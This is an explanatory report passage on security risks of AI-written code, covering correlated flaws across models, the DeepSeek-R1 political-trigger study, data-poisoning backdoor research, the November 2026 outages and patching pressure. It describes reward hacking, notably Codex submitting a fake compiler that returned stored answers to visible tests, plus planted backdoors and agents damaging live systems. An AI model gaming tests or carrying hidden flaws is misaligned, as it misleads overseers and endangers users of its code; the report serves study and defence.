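| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13. It improved its own programs considerably, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes on a second reading. The experiment measured whether the programs worked, not whether they were secure. A reviewer that could run tests might have broken fewer programs.

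The best second check is good at finding flaws and misses different ones from the first. It can be a test or a human reviewer rather than another model. A test that runs the program doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the code, and human reviewers may notice different things from an AI. Sashiko found kernel bugs that people had missed, which suggests that humans and AI miss partly different flaws.

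### Finding every copy

Shared flaws have one advantage for defenders. Once someone discovers the flaw in one program, everyone knows what to look for in the others, whereas 1,000 unrelated flaws in 1,000 programs would each have to be discovered separately.

This works well for invented packages, because a registry can block a name once and protect users of every model. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its existing rules left only 41 of the more than 100 Python names on an earlier list open to registration. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a way for model developers to stop a model from writing a package name that doesn't exist, though this wouldn't help once an attacker had registered the name.

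After a flaw is discovered in one program, the others that contain it can be hard to find. An example key that a model has copied into many programs is easy to search for, but a missing length check leaves no text to search for, and outsiders can't search private code at all. Attackers can also learn from the discovery, and they need only one program whose owner hasn't yet fixed it.

People also spread shared flaws by copying bad examples. Programmers were joining strings to build database queries long before models learned to do this from their code, and Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes without any common source. A fair test would therefore measure whether flaws in AI-written code are more alike than flaws in human code written for the same purposes. None of these studies measures that directly. Kim and colleagues cite 2024 research in which a model's code varied less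 than the code it had learned from, so it is plausible that the flaws vary less too.

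## Flaws trained into a model by accident or on purpose

Many of the flaws that models share come from ordinary public code. Training can also give a model a flaw that appears only in certain circumstances, so testers may never see it. Programmers have worried since the 1980s about a similar problem in compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions a computer can run.

### Thompson's compiler

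In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler he had altered. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this change, so he added another that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Thompson could then delete them from the source, and the login program would remain compromised "with no trace in source anywhere". He concluded that reading source code can't protect people from a tool they have no reason to trust.

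Like the compiler, a coding model affects many products, and few of its users could find a flaw by inspecting it. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) argues that flaws are harder to detect in a model. A compiler follows fixed logic, so an expert can find the extra instructions in its machine code. Nobody can read the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour in this way, and people may dismiss its insecure code as an ordinary mistake.

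But Thompson's flaw entered programs after the stage at which people normally read the code, whereas people can review the source code a model writes before they use it. A missing length check is visible in the file whatever caused it. This helps only if someone looks, and projects often merge changes made with an agent without a second person's review.

A later PhD dissertation, mentioned in a note in an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture, also describes a way to check a compiler. In outline, the method is to rebuild the suspect compiler from its source, starting with a second, unrelated compiler, and compare the result with the suspect one. This would not work for a model with a flaw from its training data, because retraining on the same data would probably reproduce the flaw.

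*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) extends Thompson's question to coding agents that modify themselves and reports that contaminating them is possible but doesn't always work.

### DeepSeek-R1 and political words

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. That November, the US security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

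CrowdStrike's researchers prepared 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. They wrote 121 versions of each task. One version didn't say whom the code was for, and the others did, with details irrelevant to the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran each version five times, which gave 30,250 prompts. Another AI model rated the security of each response from 1 to 5. A person also rated 85 of the responses, and the AI judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

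Without the extra words in the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable, close to the 16% that Cyber Daily gives for a Western competitor. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is about eight more vulnerable programs per hundred. Roughly 70% of the vulnerable programs in the Tibet version would have been expected even without the extra words.

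Mentions of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. In a follow-up test, the model built a website for a Uyghur group with a sign-up form and a page for managing accounts. The site had no login check, so anyone could open the management page and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the test several times and found severe flaws every time, while websites for a football fan club had milder flaws.

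CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training for this may have taught the model negative associations with certain names, which could then have affected its code. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour also makes it behave badly elsewhere.

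The model's refusals show that its training affected how it handles these subjects. It declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model itself. But refusing a task is different from writing careless code, and CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish what caused the careless code.

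### How strong the DeepSeek evidence is

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the instructions covered 250 prompts, so 27.2% is about 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the words had no effect and the responses were independent, chance alone would produce a rise this large in one or two of 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike's finding that several political terms had significant effects matters more, but the company did not publish the rates behind it.

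The AI judge is another possible source of error. Code often includes the name of the organisation it is for, so the code being judged may also have contained the political words. The 85 human ratings are too few to rule out an effect on the judge's scores. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results.

A researcher who posts as gersonkroiz and a collaborator tried several approaches to repeating CrowdStrike's study, without success (*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*). Their AI judge rated 85% of DeepSeek-R1's code as vulnerable even without political words, which left little room for the rate to rise. They acknowledge that they have no security background and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design.

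*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether naming a critical infrastructure sector, such as nuclear power or emergency services, changes the security of code from six models, including DeepSeek-R1. Scanners flagged 11.4% of programs when the prompt described work in one of these sectors and 14.0% when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. The study did not test political words, and DeepSeek-R1 produced code for only 43% of the prompts. For any single sector, the study could reliably detect only a change of at least about nine percentage points, slightly more than the rise CrowdStrike reported for Tibet. It is therefore good evidence against a large effect from naming a sector, but little evidence for or against CrowdStrike's claim.

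Across these three tests, the share of DeepSeek-R1's code judged vulnerable ranged from about 2% in *SecDrift* to 85% in the failed replication. Because the results vary that much between tasks and judges, an eight-point effect needs a careful independent test before anyone can rely on it.

More recently, *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reported a similar effect in another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. In tests, the model wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. When the task was an application for a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable. If that is a relative increase, a rate of 20%, for example, would rise to about 24%.

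The US government has banned DeepSeek's products from its civilian agencies. According to the Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security said agencies should also remove other companies' products and services developed using DeepSeek. That may be hard, because code usually carries no reliable record of which model wrote it.

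### Poisoned training data

Someone might also plant a flaw on purpose by poisoning the training data. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of that data, which would make large models harder to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a flaw in a model barely depended on the model's size. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a certain phrase when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough to do this reliably at any size. The 250 documents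 made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data, which included more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models' data.

The UK AI Security Institute, in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, concluded that poisoning "could be more feasible than previously believed". The backdoor tested made models produce gibberish, which users would notice immediately, but a subtle flaw in code could go unnoticed for years. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier research found harder to plant. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen material into the training data, rather than producing enough of it. In a smaller experiment with a different backdoor, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect.

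However, adding clean data can make poisoning more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which poisoned examples had little effect until the researchers mixed them with similar clean ones. In one experiment, a model trained only on the poisoned examples gave misaligned responses, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers intended, 6.7% of the time when prompts contained the trigger. Adding clean examples raised the rate to 15.7%. Without the trigger, the rate stayed close to that of the original model.

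A developer who tests each batch of training data separately could therefore approve a batch that becomes harmful when combined with others. Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, with 8 billion and about 4 billion parameters, and gave finished models additional training rather than training them from scratch.

Neither study measured whether a poisoned model writes insecure code or showed a planted flaw reaching critical software. For that to happen, the poisoned material would have to get into a widely used model's training data, and its effect would have to survive the developer's later training. The model would then have to write the flaw into critical software, and the flaw would have to pass that software's checks undetected.

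### Code written to pass the tests

Rewarding a model for code that passes tests can also teach it to satisfy the tests instead of the purpose behind them.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large tasks, each with one set of tests that the agent could see and another that it couldn't. The hidden tests added no new requirements but combined features that the visible tests checked separately. In one run, OpenAI's Codex had to write a C compiler but instead wrote a program that recognised the visible tests and returned stored answers. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

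Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run chose the fake compiler because it passed more of the visible tests. Anyone who opened the fake compiler's file would have found a 2,900-line table of answers, and testing it on almost any new program would have exposed the trick.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The researchers count the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking, their term for gaming the tests, although some of it probably reflects a lack of skill. Showing agents more of the tests that combine features did not reliably help. It reduced the gap from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database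 task but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

The problem persists in newer models. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that leading coding models still tend to obtain the answer on hard tasks rather than work it out.

A model could in principle also sabotage code deliberately, choosing both the flaw and the product to put it in.

### Rare flaws in particular places

Suppose a model helps write a million programs, including 1,000 for water utilities. Ordinary mistakes leave a serious flaw in 2% of all the programs. Training has also given the model a flaw that appears in 30% of the water utility programs and nowhere else. These numbers are invented, and *SecDrift* found no sign that naming a sector has such a large effect.

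| | All programs | Water utilities' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| With an ordinary flaw | 20,000 | 20 |
| With the trained-in flaw | 300 | 300 |

Overall, ordinary flaws are about 67 times as common as the trained-in flaw, but in the utilities' programs the trained-in flaw is 15 times as common as ordinary ones. It is also the same flaw each time, so an attacker who found it at one utility could look for it at the others.

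An inspector who checked 1,000 of the million programs at random would expect to see about 20 ordinary flaws. The inspector would have only about a one-in-four chance of seeing the trained-in flaw, and if it appeared, it would look like another ordinary mistake.

If a flaw appears in the code a model writes for utilities, an attacker who planted it would have chosen that target deliberately, whereas an accidental flaw might equally well have affected low-stakes software such as recipe websites.

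CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it. In this example, a utility that had the model write ten programs for its own systems would have a 97% chance of seeing the flaw at least once, provided its checks could recognise it. Such testing would not expose a backdoor with a secret trigger, but to activate the backdoor, the attacker would have to get the trigger into the utility's prompts.

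## The outages of November 2026

From 12 to 17 November 2026, outages hit email, air travel, banks and a classified government network, mostly in the United States, and many people suspected AI was the cause. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the main ones. Microsoft 365 failed first. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide, customers of JPMorgan's Chase bank had trouble reaching their money, the National Security Agency (NSA) lost its classified network, and Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay went down. Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages, and *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) adds a system failure at United Airlines that month.

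Most of these organisations blamed their outages on system upgrades that went wrong, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Stanciuc cites. None of them called its outage an attack.

AI could contribute to a failed upgrade in several ways. It might find the flaw that the upgrade was meant to fix, or write the faulty upgrade. An AI agent might also make a bad change directly to a live system. Or people might install upgrades too quickly because they fear attackers who have AI. Of these, only a faulty upgrade written by AI would put a model's mistake into critical software through code the model wrote.

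### Microsoft's July defect

Microsoft 365 includes Exchange Online, the email service of many businesses and governments. The outage began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November, late morning in New York, and lasted until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

Connections to Exchange Online pass through a group of servers called the network gateway. In July, Microsoft had installed a Windows fix made only for these servers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the fix passed load testing and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

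The fix had a locking defect. While one processor core holds a lock on some data, other cores that need it have to wait. Under heavy load, this waiting used up a server's processing power and memory until the server stopped responding. The more cores a server has, the more of them can be stuck waiting, so the newest and most powerful machines were the most vulnerable. Microsoft had focused its load tests on weaker hardware with fewer cores.

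Three things then increased the load on each server. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, automatically switched to the gateway that Exchange Online uses. Nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity was also out of service. In its preliminary report, Microsoft attributed this to an unrelated fault the day before, but in its final report it attributed it to planned maintenance. Finally, North American traffic reached its daily peak.

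With 14% of the capacity gone, each remaining server had to carry about 16% more traffic (1 ÷ 0.86), even before the extra load from Teams. When a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to healthy ones, which is normally the right response. But the healthy servers had the same defect, and the extra traffic triggered it in them too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding. If people kept trying to connect at the usual rate, the remaining fifth would have received about five times their normal traffic.

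According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), barriers meant to keep a failure in one region from spreading to others did not work, and Microsoft's preliminary report did not explain why.

Restarting the servers didn't help at first because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change didn't help either, since they work on recent changes and this one was months old. Engineers had to write a new update that returned the code to its earlier behaviour, and they began installing it 15 hours after the outage started. Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint recovered sooner because they could move to other infrastructure, while Exchange Online was too big to move.

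In its final report, Microsoft (2026) said the three conditions were normal, even in combination, and would not have caused a disruption without the defect. Like the flaw in the invented pump controller, the defect got through tests that never triggered it. A load test on the newest servers might have exposed it, but a more gradual rollout probably would not have, because the fix had already run everywhere for three months.

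### Who or what wrote the July fix

Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents caused the outage, according to *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage* (Lacsina, 2026). The company's detailed explanation supports this, since none of the events it describes required an AI agent.

But the statement doesn't settle whether a model helped write the July fix. Its denial about agents may cover only an agent breaking a live system in November, not a model drafting a few lines of code in July. The executive summary of the final report describes how the defect behaved but not how it came to be written.

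A model could have been involved, since Microsoft was already reporting substantial use of AI in its code by spring 2025, though Windows networking code may have contained much less of it. Programmers also made mistakes with locks long before AI could write code. Microsoft may be able to tell from its records who or what wrote the change, but outsiders cannot tell from the failure itself.

There is also no sign that the July fix was a rushed response to a flaw found by AI. The available accounts don't describe it as a security patch, and it went through load testing. So the best-documented outage of the week gives little support to either popular explanation, that AI wrote bad code or that people rushed to patch flaws AI had found.

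### The banks and the NSA

The second explanation, which comes mainly from the banks and the NSA, is that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws temporarily overwhelmed their systems. On 18 November Stanciuc described a Washington Sun report in which three anonymous people familiar with private talks in Congress said that bank executives and the NSA had given members this explanation. A congressional official told the paper that organisations were trying to install many patches at once.

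*'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports a similar account from a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team, who linked badly implemented patches to both the NSA outage and the bank outages. Warner is the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, so his office may well have good information. But it may also have heard the same private briefings as the Sun's sources, in which case the two reports are not independent.

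Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, publicly backed the explanation on 24 November. In *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, Betz (2026) reports that he attributed the recent glitches to what Betz calls "real-time AI cybersecurity patching" and said that customers' money was safe. Moynihan should know what happened at his own bank, though not necessarily at JPMorgan. But he has a reason to prefer this explanation, because an outage caused by protecting customers from hackers sounds better than one caused by neglect.

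Betz's phrase could mean that people were patching flaws that AI had found, or that AI was doing the patching. Bank of America's October disclosure fits the first meaning better. According to a CNBC report that Forlini cites, the bank had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. The disclosure came before the outages, so the bank can't have invented the patching effort as an excuse for them.

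Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), a fact-check published on 18 November, rated the Sun's claim misleading because public explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted it. It said the broader idea that AI-driven patching had caused the whole wave of outages was unproven. Moynihan's remarks came six days later, so the fact-check could not consider them.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials said the incidents were unrelated, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee there was no evidence of a link. The head of the US bank regulator, Jonathan Gould, called the JPMorgan outage an "isolated incident" but plans a thorough investigation. *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (Kitson, 2026), a summary of Reuters reporting, includes these statements.

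Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because two banks that each break their own systems with their own patches have had unrelated incidents, even if both were hurrying for the same reason. Rubio also noted that security updates can make systems unstable for a while. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, came closer to the patching account when he said, according to Tangermann, that new technology pushed "on top of really old computer systems" had overwhelmed them. The contradiction Crosscheck found is more serious because it concerns what the organisations said about their own outages.

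Hurried patching probably contributed to at least some of the bank outages. The evidence is weaker for the NSA, since it comes from anonymous sources and a senator's office. There is no good evidence that fixes for AI-found flaws played a part at the FAA, Apple or United.

### Finding, writing and deploying

None of the people who blame patches have said publicly which patches failed, what flaws they were meant to fix or who wrote them. That matters because a patch for a flaw found by AI can come from a person, a model or a software supplier whose customers never see the code.

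| Possible role of AI | Microsoft 365 | Banks and the NSA |
|---|---|---|
| AI found the flaw that the change was meant to fix | No evidence | Reported by several people, including one bank's chief executive |
| AI wrote the faulty change | Not disclosed | No evidence |
| People deployed the change too fast, under pressure from AI-found flaws | Unlikely, since it passed load tests and ran for three months | Reported, but official accounts differ |
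| An AI agent broke a live system | Microsoft denies it | No evidence |

Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, suggested to Forlini that AI might share the blame in another way. He said a tool can find a vulnerability in seconds without identifying what else depends on the faulty code, and the person who approves the patch sees "a recommendation, not the systems it touches". His explanation is plausible, but he was describing how such failures can happen, not what investigators had found at a particular bank.

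A correct patch can also cause an outage. Suppose a bank learns that an old encryption method is unsafe and installs a patch that switches it off. If a twenty-year-old payments program can use only that method, it stops working as soon as the patch goes in. To catch the problem beforehand, the bank would have to test the patch with the payments program, because even a careful reading of the patch would not reveal a dependency in another program.

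More patches mean more chances for this to happen. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, a record, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to the Journal's figures. Suppose that a company installs every fix and that each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing an outage (both assumptions are invented, and real companies use only some of Microsoft's products). With 170 fixes, the chance of at least one outage is:

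1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁷⁰ ≈ 8%

With 1,400 fixes, the chance is about 50%. If the company also has less time to test each fix and the risk per fix doubles, the chance rises to about 75%. To keep it at 8%, the company would have to cut the risk per fix to roughly an eighth of its original level.

### Java4Shell and the pressure to patch

Installing fewer patches carries its own risk, because attackers can use AI to find and exploit the flaws those patches fix. On 17 November the security company Calif revealed Java4Shell, a flaw in the widely used programming language Java. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World* that a Calif researcher found it with a new OpenAI model built for cybersecurity.

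The flaw is in Java's decoder for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary text. When the decoder receives 64 letter As followed by a single equals sign, it corrupts the computer's memory. That would normally just crash the program, but with the model's help, the researchers controlled the corruption well enough to read sensitive data or run their own code on the machine. They could use the flaw to break into Keycloak, a login system whose users include NASA and the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

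The researcher found the flaw in about an hour and developed a working attack in two more, and the AI use cost less than $200. These figures cover one successful search and leave out any failed ones, as well as the cost of the researcher's expertise. Even if the total cost were a hundred times higher, it would be small compared with what criminals might gain from a flaw in software that about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use.

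Java4Shell became public after most of the November outages, so it works better as an example of the pressure on companies than as an explanation for the outages.

By late November 2026, the year's publicly documented vulnerabilities had reached 100,000, and attackers had exploited more than 1,300 of them, according to figures Kitson reports from Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck. Kernel developers also made far more fixes than in previous years.

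Only about 1.3% of the documented vulnerabilities have known exploits, and that count includes only exploitation that someone noticed. A company that could identify those vulnerabilities in advance could delay its other patches, but attackers choose their targets after the flaws become public. A patch can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new code shows where the flaw was. If a model can turn that information into an attack within hours, a company that spends two weeks testing a patch before installing it is exposed for most of that time.

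A company therefore has to weigh two risks for each patch. In an invented example, waiting a week to test a patch carries a 0.1% chance of a break-in that costs $100 million, and installing it untested carries a 1% chance of an outage that costs $5 million. The expected losses are $100,000 for waiting and $50,000 for installing it now, so installing it now is better. If the chance of a break-in is only 0.01%, the expected loss from waiting falls to $10,000, and testing first is better. A company that rushes out a patch and has an outage may therefore have made a reasonable decision, but it is probably unreasonable to rush out every patch regardless of the flaw it fixes.

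### Agents acting on live systems

Microsoft's denial was about AI agents, which can cause outages without leaving any flawed code behind. An agent with permission to manage servers might cause immediate damage by deleting a database or changing the wrong setting. Landymore (2026) writes in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* that Meta and Amazon have had critical incidents after an AI agent malfunctioned or someone used one recklessly.

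The two problems need different safeguards. A company can limit what an agent may do, require a person to approve risky commands and revoke the agent's access if something goes wrong, but none of these measures removes a flaw from code that an agent wrote last year. The July defect illustrates the second problem, whoever wrote it, because it lay dormant for months and the usual tools could no longer undo it.

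AI agents may take on a larger role in responding to outages. According to memos that Reuters obtained, Microsoft declared an internal "Code Red" after the November failure, making the response its engineers' highest priority. *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* (Castro, 2026) reports that the company aims to resolve future worldwide failures within an hour. During the November outage, engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats, partly because the diagnostic data they needed was spread across several internal systems. Microsoft plans to use more AI agents to search such data and help diagnose problems.

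An agent that only reads logs can't do much direct harm, though a wrong diagnosis could mislead engineers. If the agent can also restart servers or reroute traffic, a mistake could make an outage worse. Microsoft's rerouting system, which didn't use AI, worsened an outage this way in November.

### A passing peak or a lasting problem

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that companies are going through a "bell curve" of discovery and patching. He said he hopes the number of fixes will peak and then fall as companies clear old flaws from their software. He compared the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but much better than letting the bridge collapse.

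Jeff Collins, chief executive of the technology company WanAware, told Forlini that AI finds vulnerabilities "at machine speed" while testing and deployment remain "stuck at human speed". He thinks more patching won't fix this mismatch.

Who is right depends partly on how many new flaws programmers and models add while companies fix the old ones. Suppose a company's software has 10,000 flaws that current models can find, and each year the company fixes 40% of those that remain. The table shows how many flaws it fixes each year for two rates of new flaws (all the numbers are invented).

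| Year | Fixes if new code adds 1,000 flaws a year | Fixes if new code adds 4,000 flaws a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 2,080 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 1,648 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 1,389 | 4,000 |

The number of fixes falls towards 1,000 a year in the first case, as Steinhauer hopes, but never falls in the second, because new flaws arrive as quickly as the company removes old ones. AI-written code could push a company towards the second case if it increases the amount of code faster than it reduces the flaws in each line. Better models could also restart the surge. If a new model in year 3 could find another 5,000 old flaws in the first company's software, the number of fixes that year would be 4,080 instead of 2,080.

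The figures for Microsoft's updates are not yet enough to decide between these views. The security company Qualys counted more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that Microsoft addressed in November, down from the roughly 1,400 that the Journal reported for October. The drop covers only one month, and the two counts may not cover the same things. The November figure was still almost 20 times that of a year earlier.

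Collins also assumes that testing will stay slow. Companies could use AI to write more tests and to work out which other programs a patch might affect, and they could install patches on a few machines first. But faster testing could still miss defects. Microsoft load-tested its July fix but missed the defect because it ran the tests mostly on the wrong machines.
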